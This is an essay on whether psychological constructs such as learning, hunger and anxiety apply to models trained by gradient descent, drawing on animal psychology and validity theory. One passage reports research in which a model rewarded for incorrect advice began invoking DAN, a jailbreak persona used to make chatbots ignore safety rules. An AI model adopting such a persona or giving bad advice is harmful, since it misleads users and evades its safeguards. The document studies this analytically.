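# Which behavioural constructs apply to machine learners: learning, reward, motivation, habit, play and emotion in models trained by gradient descent

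## Behavioural constructs and machine learners: the background

A behavioural construct is a theoretical term that explains a pattern of behaviour. Scientists infer it from the pattern because they cannot observe it directly. Examples include hunger, motivation, habit, play and anxiety. Psychologists and biologists developed these terms to explain living organisms, but researchers now apply many of them to gradient-trained models. These are computer models with internal numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts in small steps, each in the direction that improves a numerical score. They include the language models behind chatbots and many programs that learn a game by playing it. Using a construct from one kind of subject to explain another is called transfer. Transfer may work for habit and fail for hunger, so each construct has to be examined separately, starting with how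 it is used to explain animals.

### What a construct adds to a list of reflexes

A rat that has gone a day without food eats when food appears, runs faster towards it and presses a bar more often to get it. Time since the last meal is only one cause of this behaviour. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* also lists the amount and kind of food in that meal, because programming a robot's drives required a list of such causes.

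If each pairing of a cause with an effect is a separate reflex, three causes and three effects need nine links. A single internal state between them reduces this to six, three leading in and three leading out. With ten causes and ten effects, the number falls from a hundred to twenty. The larger gain is that we can predict new results. If hunger is one state, a new cause that makes a rat eat more by increasing its hunger should also make it run faster and press harder, even if nobody has tested those combinations. A list of reflexes gives no reason to expect this. If a drug makes rats eat more without making them work for food, either the drug does not act on hunger or "hunger" covers two things.

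Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, reported that learning theorists of their day broadly agreed on how to define a drive such as hunger. They treated it as an intervening variable, a quantity that stands between what the experimenter does and what the animal does. The experimenter produces hunger by withholding food for a stated number of hours and measures it by the running, bar pressing and eating that vary with those hours. Satiation was a third operation, left implicit in the definition. Thirst is a different construct because its causes and effects group differently. For example, salty food makes an animal drink.

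Constructs can be wrong, which is part of what makes them scientific. Hunger survived as a construct, but experiments ruled out the simple version, in which food is rewarding only because it relieves hunger. If that version were right, rats would work hard for nutrients delivered straight into the stomach. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, rats in some studies did not press the bar for them at all, and in the more successful studies they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. When a mouthful of saccharin came with the infusion, they learned to press.

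### Gradient descent

Training by gradient descent applies one rule over and over:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the model's error rises as that weight increases, so subtracting the slope from the weight moves the weight in the direction that reduces error.

A simple model multiplies its input by a single weight. If the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, the weight should be 3. If the weight starts at 1, the model outputs 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (output − target) × input, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. The next step is smaller, taking the weight to 2.28, because the slope has flattened to −9.6. A step size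 of 0.3 would have moved the weight past 3 to 5.8 and nearly doubled the squared error, which is why engineers keep the steps small.

Gradient descent calculates a slope for each of the billions of weights in a large language model. When the score is something to increase, such as a reward, the sign of the update flips, so the weights change in the direction that raises the score instead of lowering it.

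The gradient descent update rule has no term for wanting, expecting or fearing, but this alone does not rule out applying those constructs to a trained model. A complete account of how synapses change strength would have no such term either, yet rats still get hungry. The rule describes how the weights change, and one still has to find out whether the resulting behaviour has the pattern a construct describes.

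### Three kinds of learner

The simplest case is an agent that learns by trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. The agent receives an observation, such as its position in a maze, and selects an action. The environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward over time more probable. Such an agent is useful for comparison with animals because its training included no text. If it stops acting after a run of outcomes it could not control, it cannot have picked up the pattern from a psychology textbook.

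A language model is first trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, including textbooks on behaviour and descriptions of creatures that are hungry, anxious or bored. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and gradient descent raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards. For the rewards, the model produces answers, people or another program grade them, and training makes answers like the highly graded ones more probable. This gives a language model some of the same history as an agent that learns by trial and error.

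In ordinary use, the weights of such a model stay fixed, while the context, the text or other material it receives at the time, varies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares the context to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge that only further training can alter. This difference matters a good deal to what we mean by "learning".

The remaining learner is a language model that acts through tools. van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a language model plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model writes down, such as running code or opening a page, then feeds the results back as text and repeats. It may also store notes for later retrieval, so the whole system can change its behaviour over time without any change to the model's weights. van Duijn and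 colleagues point out that the larger system can have an ability that the bare model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, adding explicit steps for reasoning and checking enabled reasonable play where coordination had failed. A construct might likewise fit the system but not the model inside it, so anyone who applies one has to say which they mean.

### Traffic between the fields

Psychologists were designing machines that learn before the digital computer existed. The American psychologist Clark Hull was thinking about a machine with higher mental functions by 1926, according to *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991). A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) adds that he read a new translation of Ivan Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes* just before he left Wisconsin for Yale in 1929. Pavlov had shown that a dog salivates to a bell after the bell has regularly preceded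 food. Also in 1929, Hull and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced in *Science* a device that could be conditioned in a similar way. They wrote that learning and thought were "by no means necessarily a function of living protoplasm".

Their machine had push buttons for stimuli and a lamp for the response. One button stood for food and lit the lamp at once. Another stood for the bell and at first did not light the lamp. The circuit ran through U-shaped tubes of toluene and mercury. When a wire heated a tube, the toluene expanded and pushed the mercury up until it closed an electrical contact. Holding down the bell button for a couple of seconds warmed the first tube and closed its contact. Pressing the food button then lit the lamp and also sent current through that contact to heat a second tube, whose mercury rose and connected the bell button to the lamp. For a while afterward, the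 bell button lit the lamp on its own. If the food button was not pressed, the second tube stayed cold and no connection formed.

Hull and the engineer Robert Krueger soon replaced the tubes with storage cells. Charging a cell stood for learning, and discharging it stood for extinction, the fading of a response once the food stops coming. A partial spontaneous recharge stood for the recovery of the response. In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson hung an iron pendulum among three electromagnets and made the weakest one the goal. An automatic device strengthened that magnet when the pendulum reached it and weakened the others when they attracted the pendulum instead. The pendulum took six attempts to reach the goal in the first round, then four, two and one in the next three, the same sequence that Hull had worked out in 1930 for a trial-and-error learner. Cordeschi calls this possibly the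 first detailed match between the performance of an organism and that of a machine, which is a little generous because Hull had calculated the organism's performance, not observed it.

Also in 1935, the engineer Thomas Ross and the psychologist Stevenson Smith completed a three-wheeled device that explored a maze of twelve forks, recorded its wrong turns on a rotating disk and made no mistakes on its second run. The British neurophysiologist Grey Walter saw Ross as a precursor. In the late 1940s Walter built his "tortoises", small wheeled robots that steered towards moderate light, turned away from bright light and backed off from obstacles. As its battery ran down, a tortoise stopped avoiding bright light and so rolled into a lit hutch where it could recharge. In the 1960s psychologists were still building machines that could be conditioned, and *A Machine Capable of Being Conditioned* (Cautela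 and Mikaelian, 1963) describes one of them.

Reinforcement learning adopted another part of animal psychology, the study of how rewards strengthen actions. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) compare it to behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable stimuli and responses. They argue that both attribute learning to reward and punishment and leave internal states out of the theory. They also blame this inheritance for the trouble that present systems have in recombining familiar parts. That claim is weaker, because many reinforcement-learning agents build up internal representations and some plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The exclusion of internal structure therefore describes the field's founding attitude better than it describes the agents. The paper also likens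 habit formation in animals to the point at which an agent's choices stop changing, but stable behaviour isn't enough to establish a habit. An agent whose choices have settled might still change them as soon as the reward loses its value, whereas an animal acting out of habit would not.

Ideas have also moved in the other direction. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* includes animal hunger in the mathematical definition of reward. In this model, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces a computed drive, so the same food is worth more to a hungrier animal.

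A broader programme began when Iyad Rahwan, a computational social scientist, asked himself why only computer scientists studied algorithms. He gathered 22 colleagues from fields as far apart as robotics and anthropology (Quanta Magazine, *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying machines by experiment and observation, as biologists study animals, as well as by benchmark scores. They adapted four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour.

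| Tinbergen's question | A bird's song | A machine's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How do nerves and muscles produce it? | How do a car's algorithm and its sensors produce a lane change? |
| Development | How did the young bird acquire it? | Which design choices, training data or experience produced a trading strategy? |
| Function | How does it help the bird survive and breed? | Why do companies keep and copy this system? |
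| Evolution | How did it arise in the bird's ancestry? | Which earlier designs does it reuse? |

The last two rows stretch the analogy furthest. Rahwan and colleagues note that animal inheritance is usually simple, with two parents and one act of transmission, whereas a change in one driverless car can reach millions of others through a software update. The four questions sort explanations, but they do not show that any particular construct applies, since one could ask all four about a thermostat.

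Interest has since shifted to agents built on language models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that the behaviour of these agents depends on their setting and history as well as on the model, and they want systematic observation and intervention to supplement the study of internals. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, distrust scores because two systems can reach the same outcome in different ways. They cite work by Raffin and colleagues on simulated walking, in which a simple oscillator that ignored sensor input was competitive with trained agents on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors were noisy, the trained agents did much worse, while the oscillator kept walking.

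### Three claims that one word can make

Someone who calls Walter's robot tortoise hungry may mean only that it rolls into its hutch on a low battery much as an animal heads for food, a resemblance anyone can check by watching.

It may instead mean that the same relations between causes and behaviour hold in both. Showing this takes experiments, and the tortoise does poorly by this standard. A rat's hunger has several causes and several effects that rise and fall together. The tortoise, as described, has only one cause, the falling charge, and one effect, its tolerance of bright light, so calling it hungry explains nothing that a single reflex would not.

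Hull's machine shows how easily resemblance can mislead. It had a second bell-like button, and if the experimenter pressed both this and the first together and then the food button, either one could afterwards light the lamp alone. This matches Hull's principle of redintegration, that each part of a compound stimulus acquires the power of the whole. But Cordeschi observes that the second button would have lit the lamp even if nobody had pressed it during training, because the mercury rose to the wires from both buttons. That fits a different principle of Pavlov's, the spread of a response to untrained stimuli. An experimenter can distinguish the two principles by leaving the second button out of training, but not by watching the lamp after the original procedure.

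In its strongest sense, the word means that the same internal process produces the behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register to show how the same behaviour can come from different processes. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry them out. Two registers can print identical totals while one adds in decimal and the other in binary. Ross accepted this limit in the 1930s. He wanted his machines to reproduce the kind of function that links stimulus to response, and he said explicitly that he was not describing the brain's structures.

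Evidence about process has to come from inside the system. Van Duijn and colleagues ask first whether researchers can read a piece of information from a model's internal activity, and then whether altering that activity changes what the model does. They find little evidence of such changes for language models and almost none for models that act through tools, partly because the work requires access to the weights. Even a clear result would describe only the machine, so researchers would also need to know how the animal does it before calling the process shared.

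Researchers do not always say whether they are claiming resemblance, shared relations between causes and behaviour, or a shared internal process. In their summary of findings, Zhang and colleagues list a study by Mozikov and colleagues twice, once for human-like decisions under the influence of emotion and once for decisions that emotion does not affect as it does in humans. Both entries could be fair if the models resembled people in some tasks and not in others, but a reader cannot tell from the word "emotion" alone which relation held and which failed. Each verdict in the following sections therefore specifies which of the three claims it supports.

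## What "learning" means when the learner is not an organism

Whether a machine learning model learns in the sense that a rat does depends on the definition of learning. Barron, Hebets and colleagues (2015), in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning*, collected definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, put the number in that collection at more than fifty.

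Many of these definitions exclude machines with a single word, because they say that learning happens in "an organism" or "an animal". The psychologists who wrote "organism" probably did so because they studied organisms, and if the word is changed to "system", a machine can qualify without any other change to the definition. One definition requires experience to act on the central nervous system. This is a more serious exclusion because it makes a particular mechanism part of what "learning" means. It would rule out a machine even if its responses to experience matched an animal's in every experiment.

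Computer scientists have their own definitions of learning. Tom Mitchell wrote in 1997 that a program learns if experience improves its performance on some class of tasks, by a stated measure. This definition suits engineers, who want improvement, but is less suited to behavioural science, because animals also learn things that do them no good, and a model trained on false answers learns to give false answers.

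### Changed behaviour or stored information

Textbooks often define learning as a change in behaviour that results from experience. This definition is easy to check but too broad. A loud bang makes an animal jump and a sprained ankle makes it limp, and neither is learning. Authors usually respond by listing exceptions, such as fatigue, injury and maturation. Machines would need their own list, because engineers can change a model's answers by rounding its weights to save memory or by altering the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, and nobody would call either learning.

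Barron and colleagues describe learning as "a structured updating of system properties based on the processing of new information", and they treat changed behaviour as evidence of this updating rather than as the learning itself. They say that machines and reflex arcs can learn. Gradient descent fits their description easily, because the weights are the properties, the training examples supply the information and the gradient gives the update its structure. But Lövdén and colleagues find this kind of definition vague, and they see a problem with the word "new", since a system can keep learning from information it has already processed. Models are often trained this way, on the same examples several times.

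De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors (2013), in *What is learning?*, object to any definition based on internal change on the practical ground that nobody knows quite what to look for inside the organism, so researchers end up going back to behaviour anyway. Only part of this objection holds for machines. An engineer can compare the weights before and after training and list every number that changed. But one still has to observe the model's behaviour to find out what it learned, because this isn't clear from the list, and adding random noise to the weights would produce a list just as long.

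### A regularity that changes a response

De Houwer and colleagues define learning as a change in an organism's behaviour caused by a regularity in its environment. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a repeated sound, two things occurring together, or an action followed by an outcome. A change caused by a single loud bang therefore does not count as learning. They use "behaviour" broadly, to include salivation and electrical activity in the brain. The change does not have to be an improvement.

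This makes learning a claim about causes, which experimenters can test. Newborn babies close their hands when something touches the palm, and the reflex later disappears. The baby has learned if the reflex disappears because of repeated touching, but not if the brain would have matured that way regardless. Experimenters could tell which by varying the amount of touching. Similarly, a dog may salivate to a light because food has regularly followed the light, or because it has had a lot of food lately. The control is a dog that gets as many lights and meals, but unpaired.

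The functional definition supports the second of the three claims distinguished earlier, that the same relations between causes and behaviour hold in two kinds of subject. It leaves open whether the internal process is also the same.

The 2013 version covered only living organisms. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2022) extended it to genes, machines and groups. *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) explains that the extension replaces "response" with "state transition", such as a rat's change from exploring a cage to pressing a lever. A behaviour is a state transition that depends on some stimulus. A system is a set of states that an observer picks out to describe change, so the observer partly decides where one system ends and another begins.

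Lab Manager's *Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* describes De Houwer's example of a school of fish. A fish at the front repeatedly meets sharks near a shipwreck and learns to avoid the wreck. The fish at the back keep following the fish ahead of them, so the school now avoids the wreck even though most of its members have learned nothing about it.

### Learning that does not show

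In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported latent learning in rats. The rats explored a maze that contained no food, and their behaviour did not appear to change. Once food was available, their earlier exploration helped them learn where it was. The rats seem to have learned something on the first visits, although this would not count as learning under a definition based on changed behaviour.

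De Houwer and colleagues reply that a cause need not come immediately before its effect. Their definition requires only that the later behaviour depend on the earlier exploration. They give the example of an animal that has more food than it can eat. Pressing a lever brings food, but the animal does not press more often until it is hungry. The relation between lever and food still caused the change, and hunger determined when it appeared. They accept that, on this view, nobody can claim that learning has occurred until behaviour has changed at least once.

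Lövdén and colleagues object that a definition that depends on behaviour describes the product of learning and misses the process. Under their definition, a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change as a result, altering both how it reacts to that information and its "behavioral potential", the range of things it could do. They intend this definition to cover machines and groups as well as organisms.

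The difficulty is measuring what a system could do but has not done. Testing an animal also gives it new experience, so a rat that finds food during a test has no longer only explored an empty maze. With a machine, the experimenter can copy the model halfway through training, test the copy with as many rewards as needed, delete it and continue training the original. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, similarly define a machine's ability as what it can do when it has the occasion. For a language model the occasion is a request, and for an agent that learns by trial and error it is a reward. The dispute therefore matters less in practice for machines than for rats, although nobody can try every request, and a model may have learned something that no test revealed.

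### Does the definition let in too much?

De Houwer accepts that evolution could be a form of learning, with the species as the system that learns. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (2023) objects that scientists reserve "learning" for animals and call indistinguishable processes in slime moulds "adaptation". It also points to materials whose response depends on what has happened to them before.

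One could draw the opposite lesson, that it is not very informative to say a language model learns. Bending a paper clip back and forth a few times hardens the metal at the bend, so that it resists the next bend more. If any change in response caused by a repeated stimulus counts as learning, then the paper clip learns too.

The definition excludes a thermostat, which responds to temperature but always in the same way. De Houwer and Hughes also distinguish learning from damaging a system and from programming it. The paper clip might count as damaged, but then we would have to decide what counts as damage. A better reply is to accept that the paper clip learns under this definition and ask more specific questions, such as whether the response depends on two stimuli occurring together or on what the system itself did. Few of these questions have interesting answers for a paper clip. Barron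 and colleagues likewise want a broad concept with narrower definitions under it. This seems right, provided that nobody takes the word "learning" in the broad sense to imply that the system expects, wants or remembers anything.

The distinction between learning and programming matters more for models. Training meets the functional definition of learning because the same training program, given data with different regularities, would have produced a model with different responses. A separate program does calculate each update and write it into the weights, so one might object that this program is programming the network. But programmers decide the rules they type in, while nobody decides what each of billions of weights should be.

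### Pretraining, further training and the prompt

The definition can be tested against three ways of changing what a language model does. The first is pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text.

| | Environment | Regularity | Response | System that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The training text | Which words follow which, across many documents | Probabilities for the next token | The network, through its weights |
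| Further training with rewards | Tasks, and grades for the model's outputs | Which outputs earn high grades | The answers or actions it produces | The network, through its weights |
| Examples in a prompt | The conversation so far | Which label goes with which kind of item | The label for a new item | The conversation, with the weights unchanged |

Each row is a causal claim that needs a control. For pretraining, one could invent names for a river and a town and train two copies of a network from the same starting weights. One copy reads documents in which the two names regularly appear together. The other is the control, like the dog with unpaired lights and meals, and reads both names just as often but in separate documents. If only the first copy then completes a sentence about the river with the name of the town, the pairing caused the change.

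In further training with rewards, the network usually does not receive its grade as input, whereas a rat tastes its food. The grade goes to the training program, which adjusts the network's weights. The reward is therefore part of the learner's environment only if the training program counts as part of the learner, at least during training. The adjusted weights remain after the program stops running. When developers train on examples of good answers instead, the regularity is between requests and answers, which makes the case closer to pretraining.

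Suppose a prompt pairs "heron" with blue, "oak" with red, "trout" with blue and "fern" with red, then ends with "otter". A capable model will probably answer blue. If shuffling the colours among the examples removes this tendency, the pairing of animals with blue and plants with red was responsible. Engineers call this in-context learning. Whether it is learning depends on which system one has in mind. If the system is the conversation, its response to "otter" has changed because of what came before. If the system is the network, the stimulus is the whole prompt, and the network has not learned, because it would have responded to the same prompt in the same way yesterday.

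The definition is also too broad when applied to prompts. De Houwer and colleagues count several stimuli at a single moment as a regularity, and they want to include learning from instructions. Nearly every prompt would therefore qualify as a regularity, simply because it contains several words. The shuffling test is stricter and more useful because it requires the response to depend on how the items go together.

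Gradient training clearly counts as learning in the sense that it relates causes to behaviour as learning in organisms does, but not yet in the sense that the underlying process is the same. Whether a model learns from a prompt depends on which system is being judged.

### Which system is the subject?

Schulz and Scheuber classify a change in a model's behaviour by whether it survives a fresh start, meaning a new conversation with nothing carried over. They call the change in-context if it disappears, because it depended on the context, and lasting if it survives, because it is stored in the weights. GPT-4's more anxious questionnaire answers after a trauma story were an in-context change. The change in the models that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed computer code was lasting.

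A temporary change can still be real. Schulz and Scheuber compare such a change to the psychosis that researchers in the late 1960s and early 1970s induced in volunteers with high doses of amphetamine. Psychiatrists regarded it as a psychotic state even though it ended within days of the last dose. But diagnostic manuals distinguish drug-induced disorders from independent ones partly by whether the disorder outlasts the drug. Likewise, anyone who claims that a treatment had a lasting effect on a model needs to show that the change persists after a fresh start.

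Agents with memory files complicate this, since the notes they store while working can change their behaviour without changing the weights. Schulz and Scheuber treat the notes as text that the system reads, so a fresh start should leave them out. An experimenter can also give the notes to a copy that has never done the work. If the copy then behaves like the experienced agent, and the experienced agent behaves like a beginner without its notes, the notes account for the change. The agent together with its files has learned, though the network inside it has not, much as the school of fish learned to avoid the wreck.

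Researchers can study any of these systems. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior* (2022) requires only that a machine's behaviour rely on "retained system changes", and a file on a disk can retain a change just as a weight can. But researchers who produce a change in one conversation and then report it as a fact about the model have mistakenly switched systems.

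### Characters as subjects

Chatbot users talk to a persona, a character with its own voice and attitudes that the model has learned from text. On the role-play account, a model that sounds anxious is playing an anxious character, and the anxiety is the character's. Schulz and Scheuber credit Gupta and colleagues with listing role-play among the explanations that researchers must rule out before claiming to have found a human process in an AI system. Another is that the model is simply continuing a story.

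Personas can also explain lasting changes. In one experiment that Schulz and Scheuber describe, researchers rewarded a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, for giving incorrect advice. After this training, the working more often included characters like DAN, a persona people had used to try to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. On the persona explanation, the rewards strengthened a character already learned from the training text, without the model representing anything about its own situation. The change would persist in new conversations. The model would have learned only to produce that character more often, but this would still be learning on the functional definition, because a regularity in the rewards changed the model's responses.

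A model's mention of DAN is fairly weak evidence that DAN is responsible for its behaviour. Bad advice and DAN may simply occur together in the training text, so a model that produces one tends to mention the other. Schulz and Scheuber propose two more direct tests. In the first, researchers remove an internal feature that they identify with the character. If the changed behaviour remains, the character was not producing it. In the second, they tell a copy of the model without the reward training to play the character, and check whether the same change appears. The second test is harder to interpret because the copy may play the character poorly, and even a convincing performance would show only that the character could produce the behaviour, not that it did so in the trained model.

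A more general problem with the role-play account is that it can explain almost anything, because nearly every human-like response would be in character for somebody. To test the account, researchers have to name the character beforehand and predict what else that character would do. For example, if the rewarded model is playing DAN, it should also break rules that have nothing to do with advice.

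An experimenter who treats a persona as the learner still has to say whether what it learns is stored in a conversation, in a memory file or in the weights. The same persona can appear in two conversations at once, and if a user gives her name in one, the name is not available to the persona in the other.

### Samples and copies

A language model usually picks each word at random from the options its training has left open, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Schulz and Scheuber therefore compare repeated runs, never single replies. A thousand runs are closer to a thousand independent samples from one model than to a thousand participants. Together they show how that model tends to respond, but they reveal little about language models in general.

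The arithmetic is standard statistics. Suppose that a researcher tests m separately trained models and takes n answers from each. Let B be the variance between models and W the variance between answers from the same model. Then

variance of the average = B/m + W/(m × n)

Suppose B is 4 and W is 100. One model with 100 answers gives a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Raising the number of answers to 10,000 only lowers it to 4.01, because more answers from one model don't reduce the variance that comes from differences between models. Ten models with 100 answers each give a variance of 0.5 with a tenth as many answers. A researcher who treated the 10,000 answers from one model as 10,000 individuals would calculate a variance of 0.01, which is about 400 times too small. Asking the model to answer as 10,000 different people doesn't solve this, because all the answers depend on the same weights.

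A claim about only one model calls for repeated runs of that model. Machines have an advantage over animals here because a model can go through an experience while an exact copy does not. An animal can't both receive a treatment and not receive it, so animal researchers compare groups and hope that the groups started out alike. Schulz and Scheuber describe the copy as the machine's own earlier functioning, kept available. Most of the 43 published studies they audited compared a model with such a copy.

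Some training programs keep running averages of recent gradients or a store of past experience, and both affect the next updates. When an experiment measures how quickly a copied model learns something new, these must be copied along with the weights. Otherwise, any difference in learning speed may come from the training procedure rather than the model's history.

Comparing a learner with a perfect copy that skipped the whole experience shows only that something in the experience made a difference. To find out what, the experimenter needs a copy that goes through the same history with one feature removed. For example, a yoked copy performs the same actions and receives the same rewards, but its rewards do not depend on what it does.

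## How to test whether a construct applies to a new kind of subject

A yoked copy can show that a model changed because its rewards depended on its own actions, but not whether "helplessness" or any other psychological word is the right name for the change. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement or experiment bears on the construct that researchers say it concerns. Psychologists have argued about how to establish it since the 1950s, mostly with tests for humans in mind.

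An invented case makes their answers easier to compare. A company uses a language model with software tools to buy machine parts. Before this agent pays an unfamiliar supplier, it can look up the supplier's registration, ask for references or order a sample. The developers count these checks and call the count a measure of wariness.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed cases where no single observation can settle what a test measures. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that test X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as academic ambition, since ambitious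 students also have reason to sweat.

More results can help to decide what a test measures. Suppose test X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt the student's thinking, but hardly at all with career aims. Ambition should correlate with career aims, so the claim that test X measures ambition becomes hard to defend. Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relations a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, as hunger does from its causes and effects.

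On this account, the company's developers should write down what they expect wariness to correlate with before they collect any data. Checks should increase after a fraud and decrease once a supplier has delivered several times. An agent that checks more should also place smaller first orders. The number of checks should not rise whenever the agent writes longer answers, because it may then be measuring wordiness.

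Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares this account with two later ones, by Samuel Messick in 1989 and later by Michael Kane, which shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from its scores. If the company wants to let agents with high counts spend money without approval, it needs an argument from the count to that decision. The argument must show that checks in a trial predict checks with real suppliers, and that agents that check more lose less to fraud. Messick also included the consequences of using a score, so the company should ask what happens to honest new suppliers who have no references yet.

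Denny Borsboom and his colleagues proposed a stricter account in 2004, in which the attribute has to exist in the subject and changes in it have to cause changes in the score. In this example, the agent must have an internal state that is its wariness, and an increase in that state must cause the increase in the number of checks. To test this, a researcher would have to find the internal variable, change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the number of checks changes too.

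### Is the network enough?

Freiesleben recommends the network for research on abilities such as reasoning. He finds Borsboom's conditions too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study the internals of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition or recalling facts about Paris. Freiesleben also objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion from a score but offer little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network.

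Borsboom objected that few psychological terms, if any, can be defined by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that this may be because psychologists have had few such relations to work with, since it is hard to test the same people on many things. It is easy to run a language model on one more test, but correlations across models require many models as well as many tests. With 20 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Models that share training data or descend from the same earlier model are not independent, so the correlation has to be higher still.

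Relations between abilities that hold in people may not hold in machines. The leading theory of human abilities closely links reasoning to working memory, and people who do well at one tend to do well at the other. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the tests are poor, or abilities are related differently in machines, or both. Freiesleben would often suspect the tests first, because benchmark design for machines is still immature. That is a reasonable first step, but researchers who always blame the test will never find out that a construct does not apply. They should decide beforehand which results would make them stop using the term for machines.

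The network is weaker evidence for states such as wariness than for abilities. A model that correctly adds numbers it has never seen together can add, whatever method it uses. But a model that acts as a wary buyer would may only be imitating one. Its training text describes how people behave after someone cheats them, so the model could reproduce the whole network from those descriptions.

Freiesleben's answer to the general form of this worry is that a causal structure, if one exists, will produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary test. Even without such a structure, the fit partly justifies using the word. This answer seems right for the claim that a machine and an animal share the same relations between causes and behaviour. Borsboom's demand for causal evidence is hard to avoid for the stronger claim that they share an internal process. Messick and Kane's questions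 become pressing when someone acts on the score. Freiesleben also mentions a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary.

Human tests are also an imperfect standard. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a nomological network (a set of predicted relations between constructs and measures), so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. If such a measure gives odd results for a machine, the measure itself may be flawed.

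### What carries over from animal models

Psychiatrists face a similar problem when they use a rat to study a human disorder. Schulz and Scheuber start from Paul Willner's criteria for judging animal models. Face validity means the animal's behaviour resembles the human condition. Predictive validity means treatments that work in people also work in the animal. Construct validity, in Willner's narrower sense, means the same ideas and evidence explain both the animal's behaviour and the human condition.

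Resemblance is usually only a reason to test whether a construct applies. Amphetamine psychosis looks like schizophrenia, but Solomon Snyder argued for treating it as a model of schizophrenia because the same drugs relieved both, which he took as evidence of a shared mechanism. Drugs can't be used to test a language model this way, because it has no receptors for them to act on. One could give it a psychological treatment as text, but its training data also include descriptions of how patients respond to treatment, so an improvement might only reflect those descriptions.

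Catherine Belzung and Maël Lemoine later divided construct validity further, into requirements for the right cause, the right mechanism, and an appropriate species and strain. A machine has no species, and it shares no biomarkers with patients, such as a hormone level that doctors can measure in blood. It can more easily meet the requirement for the right cause, because Belzung and Lemoine require only that the cause mean something similar to the subject. A shock that a rat cannot stop and a failure that an agent cannot prevent both carry the information that the subject's actions make no difference. That this information matters to the agent as it does to the rat is an assumption, as Schulz and Scheuber admit.

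Without shared biology, a likeness between two subjects supports fewer predictions. A human arm and a bat's wing contain corresponding bones because humans and bats inherited them from a common ancestor. If a bat has one of these bones, it probably has the next, even if nobody has examined that part yet. A bat's wing and a fly's wing are alike only because both are for flying. From that likeness we can predict what flight requires, such as lift, but we can't use the bat's bones to predict what is inside the fly's wing.

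Rats and people inherited similar mechanisms from common ancestors, so a drug that calms rats is worth trying in people. A machine does not share that ancestry, so its recovery tells us little about serotonin. But shared descent does not guarantee shared function, since a human arm and a bat's wing do different things. A construct defined by its causes and effects requires only similar function, so it could apply to a machine, but a construct whose definition includes a racing heart could not.

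Language models can also resemble people because they have copied them. A parrot that says "good morning" learned the sound from people and need not be greeting anyone. Copying can produce a very close resemblance without common descent or common function.

### Attributing too much and demanding too much

In the late nineteenth century, George Romanes studied animals by imagining what he would do in their place. Conwy Lloyd Morgan responded with a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. According to Cherep and colleagues, Jacques Loeb went further and regarded animals as essentially automatons driven by stimuli.

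Psychologists relearned Morgan's lesson when they tried to teach language to apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs from Allen and Beatrix Gardner. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She might have combined two known signs to make a new name, or she might have signed "water" for the water and "bird" for the bird. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, and they had not established this.

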